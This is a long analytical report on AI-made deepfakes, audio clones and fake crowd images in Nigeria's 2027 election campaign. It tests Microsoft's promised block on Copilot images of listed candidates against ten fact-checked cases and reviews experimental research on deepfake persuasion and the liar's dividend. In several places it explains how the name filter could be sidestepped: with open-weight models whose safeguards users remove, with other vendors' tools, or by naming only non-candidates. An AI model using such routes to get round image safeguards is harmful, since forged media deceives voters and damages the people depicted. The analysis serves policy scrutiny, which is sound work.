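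No such policy can cover open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained model itself, so anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy without sending requests to a company. Greene and his colleagues noted that such image models either have no safeguards or have ones that users can easily remove. Even if Microsoft gave INEC's list to every AI company, that would not add the list to those copies.

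The researchers thought this mattered less than it might seem, because most people lack the skill and equipment to run a model themselves. They pointed out that even Russian and Iranian influence operations had used OpenAI's tools. But the StarryAI service they tested ran an adapted open-source model on the company's computers, so its users needed no special equipment, and it refused none of the 7,200 requests. Someone who gets a refusal from Copilot could use a similar app instead.

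## AI fakes seen in the Nigerian campaign

On 1 November 2026 an X user posted a picture of Peter Obi in a hospital bed and wrote that Obi had hurt his neck on a gym treadmill. Yusuf (2026), in *Was Presidential Hopeful Peter Obi Hospitalised?*, found no mention of an injury on Obi's accounts, which showed him campaigning in several states. Two AI detectors, Sightengine and Hive, rated the picture very probably AI-made. A check for the SynthID watermark then showed that it came from OpenAI's tools.

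This fake is the closest known case to what Microsoft wants to block. It is a realistic still image of a presidential candidate, and it appeared 18 days after Leichtman's promise. A working block would have stopped Copilot from making it if the request had named the candidate. But the maker used an OpenAI tool, probably ChatGPT, and Microsoft's copy of the candidate list does not apply there. The source is slightly uncertain, because Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's image models, and pictures made that way might carry the same watermark.

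By 9 November the post had more than 67,000 views. One person replied that Obi would soon step down for Atiku, a rumour that could cost Obi votes. Yusuf took the picture's appearance on several platforms as proof of coordination, but unconnected people may have copied it.

### Fakes of the candidates

Obi had been a target before. On 10 July 2025 he denied ever meeting Sani Abacha, the late military ruler. The same day an X account posted a picture of the two men having tea, which got about 134,000 views in eight days. The Nigerian fact-checking organisation Dubawa and the news service PRNigeria found that the picture was AI-made, according to Dubawa's *AI-generated disinformation looms ahead of Nigeria’s 2027 elections*. Some people believed it anyway, and one wrote that Obi had lied about Abacha. A similar picture showed Tinubu at the same tea table.

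A fake can also flatter its subject. On 30 May 2025 a YouTube channel published a 49-minute video of Obi seemingly praising Ibrahim Traoré, the military leader of Burkina Faso, in a dignified speech. Emudianughe's *The rise of deepfakes and the fight for digital truth* quotes him apparently telling Traoré that he saw "courage, not rebellion" in him. Obi's admirers might like that line, but his opponents could use it as evidence that he approves of coups.

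The main victim of a fake image is sometimes someone pictured with the candidate. In April 2026 Facebook users shared an image of Tinubu shaking hands with the activist Omoyele Sowore, claiming it proved that the president was paying Sowore to discredit opposition figures. allAfrica's *Ignore AI-generated image showing Nigerian activist Omoyele Sowore shaking hands with president* (2026) reports that Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation, judged the image AI-made because of the weak grip and the overly smooth skin and finger joints. Sowore also called it a fake. A name filter might have incidentally protected Sowore, because a request for the picture would probably have included Tinubu's name.

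Fake audio has caused at least as much trouble as fake pictures. In May 2026 somebody added AI-made voice notes imitating President Tinubu to an Instagram video by the activist Martins Otse, known as VeryDarkMan. In the voice notes, Tinubu seemed to admit that he let insecurity continue for political reasons, and to threaten the South-east with more of it. Bayo Onanuga, a presidential adviser, called for Otse's prosecution over the voice notes. Premium Times' *Presidency calls for VDM’s prosecution over alleged Tinubu’s voice notes* compared the clip with Otse's original and found that he had never posted them. He had played a real campaign clip, in which Tinubu told voters not to re-elect him if he failed to deliver electricity.

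The best-known Nigerian fake of the 2023 election was a recording too. Hours before the presidential vote, people heard what sounded like Atiku, his running mate and another politician discussing how to rig it. According to TechCabal's *Road to 2027*, fact-checkers found unnatural features that suggested the voices were AI-made. Dubawa also calls the recording a deepfake, but writes that somebody pieced it together from old speeches, which is possible with ordinary audio-editing software. A block on images would not have covered the recording, whichever account is right.

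### Fakes of everyone else

Many of the AI fakes don't show a candidate. One of the most dangerous appeared in June 2025, days after gunmen killed more than 100 people in the town of Yelwata, in Benue State. Made to look like a television report, it showed soldiers guarding cattle there while a newsreader complained that the army valued cows above human lives. Farmers and herders in the region have a long and violent conflict, so the video could have provoked revenge attacks even though it didn't mention a politician.

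A fake that exaggerates a real event can be especially persuasive. In April 2026 soldiers with armoured vehicles deployed around INEC's headquarters because officials expected a protest over the leadership of Atiku's party, the ADC. An AI-made video then showed a much larger armoured vehicle driving up to the building. One Facebook post of the video received more than 6,800 likes. In *Viral video of armoured vehicle at INEC headquarters is AI-generated*, the ICIR's fact-checkers identified it as fake because the signboard hung in mid-air and the entrance colour and street name were wrong.

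Legit.ng's *Nigeria's 2027 Elections Face a New Threat* (2026) describes two more cases. In January, Florence Ajimobi, a former first lady of Oyo State, denied making controversial remarks about the governorship race. Her office said a forensic review had found altered lip movements and a cloned voice. In June, during Ekiti State's governorship election, the fact-checking group CDD Fact Check identified an AI-made image of voters supposedly queuing to sell their votes.

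In August, the armed forces disowned an AI-generated video that showed General Olufemi Oluyede, the chief of defence staff, making partisan remarks. iAfrica's *Nigerian Military Disowns AI-Generated Video of Defence Chief Making Political Statements* notes that most earlier AI impersonations in Nigeria had been commercial, such as fake advertisements that showed broadcasters promoting miracle drugs. A video of a general appearing to take sides in an election is more serious in a country with a history of coups.

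### Could the block have stopped them?

The table below lists ten fakes from 2025 and 2026. In each case, a fact-checker, a journalist, or the person or institution shown identified the fake as AI-made. The list is not complete. Microsoft has not announced when it loaded INEC's names, so the last column uses the date of Leichtman's promise, 14 October 2026.

| Date | Fake, and where it spread | Evidence that it was fake | Tool | Listed candidate? | Still image? | After the promise? |
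|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Obi's speech to Traoré, on YouTube | Emudianughe presents it as a deepfake | Unknown | Yes | No | No |
| June 2025 | Soldiers guarding cattle, on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram | PRNigeria's check | Unknown | No | No | No |
| July 2025 | Obi with Abacha, on X | Check by Dubawa and PRNigeria | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No |
| January 2026 | Ajimobi's remarks, on social media | Forensic review, according to her office | Unknown | No | No | No |
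| April 2026 | Tinubu with Sowore, on Facebook | Visual flaws and Sowore's denial | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No |
| April 2026 | Armoured vehicle at INEC, on Facebook and X | Visual flaws and wrong location details | Unknown | No | No | No |
| May 2026 | Tinubu's cloned voice, on social media | Comparison with the original video | Unknown | Yes, by voice | No | No |
| June 2026 | Ekiti voters selling votes, platform not reported | CDD Fact Check's finding | Unknown | No | Yes | No |
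| August 2026 | Defence chief's partisan remarks, platform not reported | Military's denial | Unknown | No | No | No |
| November 2026 | Obi in hospital, on X | Two AI detectors and a watermark | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Five of the ten fakes in the table depict or imitate a listed candidate, and four of the ten are still images. Three fit both descriptions: Obi with Abacha, Tinubu with Sowore, and Obi in hospital. Only the hospital picture appeared after Microsoft's promise, and its watermark points to another company. So the table contains no fake that Microsoft's block clearly could have stopped.

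That is a harsh test of a promise made in October, since nine of the ten fakes are older. If the block had been running since May 2025 and every maker had used a Microsoft tool, it could have stopped three of the ten, or perhaps five if it also covered video and voices. It would still have missed the other five, which show either people who are not on INEC's list or no one recognisable.

No Microsoft product appears in the "Tool" column, but that is weak evidence that nobody used one. Fact-checkers identified the tool in only one case, and their methods detect some companies' images more easily than others. According to UA.News' *Google opens access to AI watermark detector*, Google's public SynthID detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao. A Nigerian journalist who checks a Copilot picture with it might therefore find nothing, particularly if X or Facebook has removed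 the content credentials.

Fact-checkers mostly choose claims that have spread widely, in public and in a language they can read, so fact-checked cases are not a random sample either. This favours fakes of Obi and Tinubu, and the table has none of a state assembly candidate. Such fakes may be very rare, or many may be in local WhatsApp groups that no fact-checker has seen. The difference matters a great deal to Microsoft's plan, because assembly candidates make up most of INEC's list.

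The sample also leaves out every fake that a filter prevented, so the table cannot be used to estimate how many the existing filters stopped. If Copilot refused a hundred requests for forged pictures of Atiku in November and the users gave up, no fact-checker would know.

It also ends before the final weeks of the campaign, when fakes are most dangerous. The fake recording of Atiku came out hours before the 2023 vote. Dubawa notes that in Bangladesh, a deepfake video of a candidate announcing her withdrawal appeared just before the January 2024 election. Someone planning a similar fake in Nigeria has reason to wait until January, when there will be little time to expose it.

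### Invented crowds and false announcements

One suspected AI fake came from President Tinubu's own staff. Tinubu held a rally in Jos, the capital of Plateau State, on 14 November. The next day Dada Olusegun, one of his media aides, posted a picture of a huge crowd with the caption "Plateau State for PBAT". X users accused him of posting an AI fake, and some shared videos of empty seats at the same event, according to a Leadership report on allAfrica. Olusegun then deleted the picture, Naija News reported in *Presidency Deletes AI Generated Photo Of Plateau Rally After Backlash* (2026).

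Atiku's spokesman joked that Tinubu's imaginary supporters must have hovered through the speech, according to Naija News' *Presidency’s AI Forgot Crowds Need Seats* (2026). The deletion makes the accusation more believable but doesn't prove it, and the news reports cite no forensic test. Mohammed Idris, the information minister, rejected claims that the ruling party had used AI to invent crowds and said that the opposition was doing it, according to Linda Ikeji's Blog in *FG breaks silence on AI-doctored campaign rally photos*. The blog quotes no evidence from him for his claim about the opposition.

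Microsoft's block would be a poor defence against a fake crowd picture like this. A user can ask for a stadium packed with people in party colours without typing "Tinubu", so a name filter would have nothing to match. The block is also designed to protect candidates from forgers, but an invented crowd helps the candidate and deceives voters. Such pictures may be common, as Lois Ugbede, an editor at Dubawa, told DW that parties were already using inflated crowds to exaggerate their support.

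Candidates can be unfairly accused of faking crowds. In Nasarawa State, critics shared two pictures of an event held by Ahmed Wadada, who was seeking the ruling party's nomination for governor, and said that AI had enlarged the crowd in one of them. Legit.ng's *APC gov aspirant accused of using AI-generated photo to exaggerate crowd* reports that the suspect picture did not appear on Wadada's Facebook or Instagram pages. A supporter may have made it without asking him, or an opponent may have made it to embarrass him.

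False announcements can be made with even less technology. In November, INEC disowned a poster claiming that it had reaffirmed the ADC's disputed leadership. *AI, fake voter records raise new risks for 2027 elections* (Umeh, 2026) reports that the poster carried INEC's logo and a picture of Mohammed Haruna, one of its national commissioners. Anyone with a basic design app could have made it. If the forger did use AI, the candidate list would not have helped, because Haruna is an official, not a candidate.

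### Old footage and altered photographs

People can often mislead voters about a candidate without making a new picture of that candidate. In September 2026 Obi posted photographs of a meeting with young Nigerian professionals in Washington. An altered version soon appeared on Facebook, showing Ngozi Orabueze, a Biafran separatist leader, sitting in the row behind him. Africa Check, in a report republished by allAfrica, compared it with the original and found that someone had flipped the photograph and inserted or altered the woman. It did not establish whether they had used AI. A name filter in Copilot would probably have missed such an edit, because the user could have uploaded Obi's photograph and named only Orabueze, who is not a candidate.

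Several similar fakes have been reported, though none of the reports establishes that AI was involved. Africa Check, on allAfrica, found that an image of Tinubu at the United Nations General Assembly in September was doctored; his deputy had attended in his place. Vanguard reported on allAfrica that in June the Abuja police disowned an altered video of Obi addressing officers and traced the footage to a 2024 party dispute. In November the wife of Anambra's governor said someone had doctored a video of her son dancing to a song for Obi, according to Naija News' *Soludo’s Wife Disowns Viral Video Of Son Campaigning For Peter Obi* (2026).

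The simplest method is to put a false caption on a real video. In August Facebook users shared footage of a march for Obi in Calabar as if it were new, but Africa Check found that it dated from 2022, according to allAfrica. In November an X user posted a video of a huge crowd, claiming it showed Obi campaigning in Jos. The video showed supporters of the Gambian president, Adama Barrow, according to HeadTopics' *Viral Video Misidentifies Gambian Election Footage as Peter Obi Campaign in Nigeria* (2026), which cited a check by the Nigerian newspaper TheCable. The post had more than a million views by 12 November, about 15 times as many as the AI-made picture of Obi in hospital had on 9 November.

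Two posts are too few to generalize from, but a larger review found a similar pattern. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that year, from a collection compiled by the magazine WIRED. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of them, and estimated that content similar to the deceptive half would have been cheap to make without AI. NewsGuard's more recent count for the American midterms is consistent with this, since most of the viral falsehoods it found did not rely on AI-made images.

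All ten fakes in the Nigerian table were at least potentially deceptive, but only because fact-checkers look for deception. Nigerians also make plenty of AI jokes. Dubawa describes clips of Interpol officers marching Tinubu away and of Tinubu in a fistfight with Olusegun Obasanjo, a former president. Dubawa worries that such clips make people cynical about real news, though most viewers would recognise them as jokes.

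The review's argument about effort is less convincing for some newer fakes. Relabelling footage of a Gambian crowd takes almost no effort, but a believable photograph of Obi in a hospital bed would once have taken a skilled editor some time, and a 49-minute speech in his voice would have required a good impersonator. Blocking AI images therefore removes an easy way to make specific, personal forgeries. It does much less against false claims about crowds, because real footage is plentiful.

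### How fakes travel in Nigeria

Nigerians may share AI fakes where no platform can see them. The research firm SB Morgen Intelligence (SBM) surveyed 829 people in eight states, covering all six geopolitical zones, in April and May 2026 for *The Algorithm and the Ballot Box*. In July TechCabal reported that 52.1 per cent of them named social media, including WhatsApp, Facebook, X and TikTok, as their main source of political news.

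For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because SBM covered only eight of Nigeria's 36 states and TechCabal does not explain how SBM chose the respondents. Readers can safely conclude that social media is a leading source of political news, but not that most Nigerian voters depend on it.

SBM's report also estimates that 95.1 per cent of Nigerian internet users use WhatsApp. That is a share of internet users, not of all voters. iAfrica puts the number of internet users at 109 million, so if both figures are right, about 104 million Nigerians use the app.

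WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. It therefore can't search private chats for forged pictures to label or remove, as Facebook can with public posts. Fact-checkers don't see these pictures either until someone sends them in. Dubawa reports that a woman from Yelwata saw the fake video about the cattle on Facebook. By the time she shared it with an acquaintance who could check it, it had already moved from WhatsApp to Telegram.

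The best argument for Microsoft's approach is that a fake may be impossible to recall once it reaches a WhatsApp group, and blocking it in Copilot prevents it from being made there in the first place. Microsoft's reporting channel and its offer to join a situation room are of little use for a picture that circulates only in private.

Many recipients say they check what they receive. In SBM's survey, 53.3 per cent said they compared political claims with other news sources, and 20.9 per cent said they searched online. About 12 per cent said they did not check before believing or sharing. The true share who do not check is probably higher, because people tend to overstate their good habits in surveys.

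SBM found a much higher figure in the South-east, where 42.7 per cent did not check and only 38.9 per cent were worried about AI-made political misinformation. These regional results may be unreliable. If the eight states had equal shares of the sample and only one was in the South-east, the results would be based on about 104 people and have a margin of error of more than nine points. The people in that group who did not check would also make up nearly half of all those in the survey who did not, which suggests that either the region is very unusual or there is a problem with the sample.

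Fakes in local languages are harder to check. SBM warned that AI tools can now produce convincing material in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Pidgin and many smaller languages, while fact-checkers work mainly in English and INEC monitors almost entirely in English. At the Abuja forum, Google's Adewolu Adene admitted that his company had not solved the problem either. He was answering Iveli Ube, the head of a Nigerian civil society group, who had asked how platforms deal with local expressions, Taiwo-Obalonye reported. Adene said YouTube receives about 500 hours of video every minute and relies on AI, human moderators and reports from users. A user's report does not automatically lead to removal.

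These weaknesses matter much less for a picture of Obi in hospital, which a moderator can examine without knowing Hausa, than for its caption or for cloned voices like Tinubu's. A block on images works best on content that depends least on language, so it would not make up for the platforms' poor moderation of Nigerian speech.

### Real recordings that politicians call fake

The spread of AI fakes also gives politicians an excuse to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, a benefit researchers call the "liar's dividend". Akintunde Babatunde, who runs the Centre for Journalism, Innovation and Development in Abuja, told DW about a lawmaker who made inflammatory remarks at a campaign rally and then claimed the clips were manipulated.

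DW does not name the lawmaker, but he was probably Francis Fadahunsi, a senator from the ruling APC. In August 2026, days before the election for governor of Osun State, a video spread that showed him speaking to supporters in Yoruba about the rival Accord Party. A ThisDay editorial on allAfrica translated his words as "up till the day of the election, if we see them, it is killing". The musician Davido, whose uncle was Accord's candidate, shared the clip with his millions of followers.

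Fadahunsi and his office gave three explanations in two days. On 11 August he told the television station TVC News that Davido had posted "an AI video", according to Legit.ng's *Senator Fadahunsi addresses viral threat video of him released by Davido* (2026). The same day his media office called the statement "purely political and metaphorical", Bada (2026) reported in *APC Senator Finally Clarifies Alleged Incitement Statement*. Naija News' *My Video Was Distorted* (2026) reports that on 12 August, after police had questioned him, he said that someone had cut the clip from a recording of almost 38 minutes and mistranslated it, and that he had meant killing Accord "with our votes".

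The second and third explanations imply that he talked about killing, so they contradict the first. He may be right about the missing context, since an editor can distort a speech without AI. But he offered no technical evidence for the AI claim. Abdulrasheed (2026), in *Police invite Osun's APC senator over viral threat*, reported that the police still summoned him for an interview over comments they considered threatening and inciting.

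In February Senator Adams Oshiomhole's office also said that a video of him massaging a woman's foot on a private jet was an AI fake. The Whistler's *FACT-CHECK* ran the video through five detection tools, which found no sign of AI. Detectors can miss signs of AI in a short, grainy clip, but the woman's response implied that the encounter was real.

In Delta State, Henry Franklin, a youth leader who supports the APC, appeared in a video threatening to make widows and orphans of people who voted for other parties. He blamed AI and hackers for the video. TheCable found no apparent manipulation and noticed that he seemed to have filmed his denial in the same car (Onodjae, 2026, *I'll make you widows, widowers, orphans*).

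Some claims of AI fakery remain unsettled. On 28 November, Ibrahim Masari, Tinubu's political adviser, said that videos of crowds chanting against the president were AI fakes, according to NigerianEye's *Masari Dismisses Anti-Tinubu Chants as AI-Generated, Defends Islamic Clerics* (2026). Earlier that month, Atiku had said that people chanted "Tinubu Must Go" at his rallies. Atiku has an obvious interest in saying so, but such chants are plausible at an opposition rally.

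Senator Steve Karimi told the Nigerian Tribune that a photograph of him with opposition politicians was AI-made, saying he had not met them for about 12 years. He may be right, but his explanation would also fit a genuine photograph from 12 years ago with a misleading new caption.

Politicians can also allege fakery before any suspect recording appears. In October the APC's spokesman, Dele Alake, accused Atiku's camp of planning to use deepfakes. Legit.ng's *ADC Slams APC Over Deepfake Allegations, Challenges Party to Provide Evidence* (2026) reported that the ADC demanded names, dates and forensic findings and said he had supplied none. If a damaging recording of an APC politician appears in January, the party's supporters will already have a reason to disbelieve it.

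Voters may distrust genuine pictures even when nobody prompts them to. In January 2026 Tinubu's X account posted a photograph of him with Rwandan president Paul Kagame in Paris. Users noticed a watermark from xAI's Grok and accused the presidency of inventing the meeting, according to The ICIR's *Grok watermark triggers doubt over Tinubu–Kagame photo* (2026). The Guardian Nigeria's *Presidency debunks AI claims over Tinubu-Kagame Paris photograph* (2026) reported the presidency's reply that the photograph was real and that staff had only used a digital tool to sharpen a poor phone picture. A campaign that used Copilot to brighten a genuine photograph could face the same suspicion, because the content credentials would record the use of AI.

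Journalists can sometimes settle whether an image is real by checking the original source. When pictures of strange-looking voters circulated after INEC published its preliminary register, many people suspected AI. Umeh reported that Olaronke Alo of the BBC's disinformation unit looked up the names on INEC's portal and found that the pictures were in the register. No such portal exists for a speech in Ilesa or a conversation on a private jet. Microsoft's block can't help in those cases either, because a politician can still deny a real video by blaming another company's AI.

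## Experiments on how voters respond to faked candidates

Leichtman said in Abuja that deepfakes may sway elections less than feared, and that voters may trust candidates less if they know those candidates have shared AI-made media. He cited American research for the second claim but named no study in the remarks that allAfrica published. Experiments give the first claim a fair amount of support, at least for famous politicians in rich countries. Some experiments support the second claim and others do not, and even where voters do lose trust in candidates, that does little to deter anonymous forgers.

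### Faked video compared with written lies

Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found no sign that a deepfake fools far more people than a written lie about the same candidate. If it did, blocking AI images would remove an unusually powerful way to deceive voters. The researchers made deepfakes with a professional actor and tested them in autumn 2020 on a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text or an impersonator's sketch. Others contained an ordinary attack advertisement or nothing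 false.

The video deceived 42 per cent of the people who saw it, the audio 44 per cent and the text 42 per cent. If the researchers split participants evenly among the six versions, each group had about 950 people, and chance alone could produce a gap of about four points between two groups. The experiment could therefore have missed a small advantage for video, but not a large one.

AI video has improved a lot since 2020. In a 2026 study at Utah Valley University, almost 60 per cent of the people who watched a deepfake thought it was real, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. That is well above the 42 per cent in the other study, but the two studies used different videos and questions, so the difference doesn't show that video is now more convincing than text.

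Amateurs can also make effective fakes. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* tested political deepfakes that a first-year undergraduate made quickly with easily available online tools, comparing them with text and synthetic audio in an experiment with 443 people. The student's videos created false memories, but they may not have worked better than plain text, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. In a follow-up, 86 to 92 per cent of participants picked out the fake story, which suggests that people do much better when warned that one of the stories is false.

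Plausibility seems to matter more than format. In a second experiment, Barari and his colleagues asked the same Americans to judge eight news clips, some real and some fake. While 89 per cent recognised a deepfake of Donald Trump resigning before the election, only 21 per cent recognised a short one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan. This suggests that a fake picture of Peter Obi in hospital after a gym accident would be more dangerous than a fake clip of Interpol arresting Tinubu.

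*Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, reviews the research and finds mixed results on whether deepfakes persuade better than other falsehoods. It describes one Dutch experiment in which participants on average rated deepfakes of a politician as less credible than videos that the researcher had manipulated by simpler means.

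These experiments mostly tested video, but Microsoft promised to block images. The closest evidence on still images is a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, also in the CIVICUS review. People who saw AI-altered images were more likely to report false memories, and AI-made video had a stronger effect. Still images therefore probably influence voters, but less than video does.

If Copilot refuses a forger's request, the forger could therefore put the same lie in a text message and, based on the 2020 figures, deceive about as large a share of its readers. The text might reach fewer people, though. Researchers showed every participant the fake, so their results don't measure which format spreads further. CIVICUS cites work suggesting that video does, because people who find a clip realistic are more willing to share it on WhatsApp.

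### Damage to the person in the fake

A fake can lower people's opinion of its target even if they don't believe it. People who saw the Warren video rated her lower than people who saw no fake. Nieman Lab, covering an early version of the paper, put the difference at 4.53 points on a "feeling thermometer", which normally runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). But the audio and text versions lowered her ratings nearly as much, and the video's effect was not statistically larger than the attack advertisement's.

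*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying result for candidates. According to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, the researchers recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021 and questioned them three times within a week. Americans saw either a real speech or a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who stormed the Capitol. Dutch participants saw either a real speech or a deepfake of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

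Most viewers doubted the fake videos, but their opinion of the politicians still fell. It fell most among people who had supported the politician, since opponents already had a low opinion of them. A fact-check straight after the video made viewers believe it less but did not restore their opinion of the politician. A media literacy warning beforehand had almost no effect. Most of the damage had faded on its own by the end of the week.

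This is a reason to stop a fake before anyone sees it, because a correction may come too late even if it arrives within minutes. It also makes Leichtman's odd phrase "unrealistic images" seem more sensible, since a block that covered only convincing forgeries would miss fakes that hurt a candidate even though nobody believes them. But satire also damages politicians' reputations, and is meant to, so such damage alone doesn't justify blocking an image.

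Few of these experiments tested fakes that flatter a candidate. An interviewee told the Institute for Security and Technology, for example, that people circulated deepfakes of Hollywood actors, Elon Musk and Donald Trump endorsing Obi in Nigeria's 2023 election.

An experiment in South Africa comes closer. Wack and Parry (2025), in *Synthetic Diversity*, studied the Western Cape independence movement, whose supporters are mostly white. Groups linked to the movement had used AI to invent non-white supporters for their advertisements. The researchers copied one of those advertisements, had AI avatars of different ethnicities read its script, and analysed the answers of 875 residents of the province. Each participant saw one avatar, except a control group that saw no video.

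Across the whole sample, sharing an ethnicity with the avatar made no clear difference. Among Black participants, however, those who saw a Black avatar thought the movement had more public support (a small standardised effect of 0.12). Their own support also seemed to rise, by 0.10, but this fell just short of statistical significance. One significant result among several tests is only suggestive, but it fits the reason a campaign might fake a crowd, which is to make its cause look more popular than it is.

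### Whether voters punish candidates who use AI

The most likely source for Leichtman's second claim is an experiment at New York University's Center on Technology Policy, though nothing confirms that he had it in mind. According to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, about 1,000 people watched advertisements for invented candidates in invented county races. Some carried the AI disclosure that Michigan or Florida requires, and others carried no label.

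Scott Brennen, who led the study, said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that the labels hurt the candidates who used AI. Viewers gave lower ratings to candidates from their own party and candidates with no party, but not to those from the opposing party, whom they already rated poorly. When an attack ad carried a label, viewers trusted the attacker less, and their rating of the target did not change. This matches Leichtman's warning to candidates.

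Brennen called the effects "pretty small", partly because many viewers never noticed the label. Leichtman, though, was talking about voters who know. If the label affects only the people who notice it, then:

effect on people who noticed = average effect ÷ share who noticed

If a label lowers average trust by one point and a quarter of viewers notice it (both figures are invented), those who notice it lower their trust by four points on average. Brennen's claim could therefore be stronger than the study's average suggests, but campaigns would rarely be affected if most voters overlook the label. Jackson (2026) reported for NPR that Brennen still held this view in July 2026, and that American candidates who had embraced AI content had seen mixed results.

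A study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested a mock advertisement for a mayoral candidate. Viewers' approval fell sharply when an AI disclaimer appeared, even in a version that contained no AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Consultants have an interest in weaker disclosure rules, and the article omits the number of participants. But if the result is right, viewers were reacting to the disclaimer rather than to any deception. An assembly candidate who labelled an AI picture of the clinic she hopes to build would then lose approval, while a forger could avoid that loss by leaving the label off.

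Neither study, as described, measured turnout, so neither supports Leichtman's further remark that sharing such material "turns people off to voting", if he meant it literally.

The best evidence against his claim is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024). In its main test, 4,451 Americans (roughly equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents) read about Democratic candidates using AI deceptively, read about Republican candidates doing so, or read nothing. People disapproved of the deception, even by their own side, but neither partisans nor independents rated the party responsible any lower. Equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too small to matter rather than just too small to detect, found no substantial change in any group.

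Participants seemed to blame the technology instead. In a related experiment with 1,985 people, 38 per cent of those who read about deceptive uses of AI wanted an immediate halt to the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29 per cent of those who read nothing.

The two sets of results may not conflict. The New York experiment asked about invented people, whom viewers knew only from the advertisement. Jungherr and colleagues asked about two parties on which most Americans had long held settled opinions. They also used short written descriptions, which may have less effect than an actual fake or weeks of news coverage. In Nigeria, this would mean that an unknown assembly candidate risks more harm from being caught using a fake than Tinubu or Atiku does.

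Labels also do not reliably protect the audience. Wack and Parry put an AI notice on half of their videos, and it made no detectable difference to support for the movement. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for written arguments about public policy, from an experiment with 1,601 Americans. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether or not people knew AI had written them. A label can apparently lower people's opinion of the messenger without making them reject the message.

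Voters can also wrongly penalize those who publish real photographs. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues tested reactions to news photographs and found that many people mistook even the real one for AI. Those who thought an image was AI-made rated the news outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, even when the photograph was authentic. Tinubu's office faced similar suspicion over a genuine photograph of him with Paul Kagame.

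### Why this does not deter anonymous forgers

A penalty works only if voters know whom to punish. For a campaign deciding whether to spread a fake:

expected loss = chance that voters learn who spread it × votes lost if they do

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a campaign would lose 10,000 votes if voters learned it had used a fake, but they find out only one time in 20. The expected loss is 500 votes, so the campaign still benefits from any fake that takes more than that from a rival. An X account with no visible link to a candidate, like the one that posted the image of Obi in a hospital bed, has no votes to lose.

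The penalty might encourage some forgeries, because a campaign could make a clumsy fake that seems to come from its rival, wait for somebody to expose it, and let voters punish the rival. Leichtman's warning is therefore most useful for material that candidates and their staff post under their own names, such as the suspect crowd picture that Tinubu's aide deleted in November.

### Politicians who call real evidence fake

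*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then read nothing more, while others read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

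Two of the experiments presented the scandal to some people as text and to others as video. The table shows how much each statement raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with staying silent. The researchers describe 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Experiment and statement | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021, "nobody can tell what is true" | 0.19 | No significant effect |
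| February 2021, blaming opponents | 0.15 | No significant effect |
| November 2022, "nobody can tell what is true" | 0.24 | No significant effect |
| November 2022, blaming opponents | 0.21 | 0.14 |

When a scandal was reported in text, falsely claiming that the story was fake reduced opposition to the politician. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of people opposed a politician who stayed silent, but only 32 to 34 per cent opposed one who claimed the story was fake. The false claim also worked better than an apology, but not significantly better than a simple denial, so politicians may gain little by alleging fakery instead of just denying the scandal.

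The video results were more reassuring, because claims of fakery failed in three of four cases. In the case where the claim worked, the politician blamed opponents. Senator Fadahunsi did something similar in Osun State when he accused Davido of posting an AI video. But the experiments ended in November 2022, when convincing AI video was rare.

Later evidence is less comforting. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that false claims of a deepfake could discredit genuine video. KSL reports that participants in the Utah study recognised real videos as real only half the time. Party loyalty makes people worse at recognising real footage. When Barari and colleagues showed people real leaked footage of Barack Obama hinting at a deal with Russia's president, 50 per cent of Republicans but only 20 per cent of Democrats thought it was authentic.

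African politicians have dismissed real recordings as AI fakes, and one case shows that this can fail. In Sudan in 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a genuine leaked recording was AI. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's post on X and found that 91.4 per cent distrusted him. This was not an experiment, and popular replies to a controversial politician are not a representative sample of the public. Many commenters also argued that AI could not yet imitate three people talking over one another with local slang and private jokes, which was a good argument in 2023 but is a poor one now.

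In a video from Ghana's 2024 campaign, the ruling party's vice-presidential candidate, Matthew Opoku Prempeh, promised to return excavators that the authorities had seized from small-scale miners. His team called the video a fake. Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025) report in *AI, Disinformation and the Battle for Truth* that four teams of forensic experts found no evidence of AI manipulation. According to the same paper, a third of the cases sent to the human rights group WITNESS for checking that year involved politicians falsely dismissing real material as AI. Journalists send in only the cases they find hard, so the share among all suspect recordings is probably lower.

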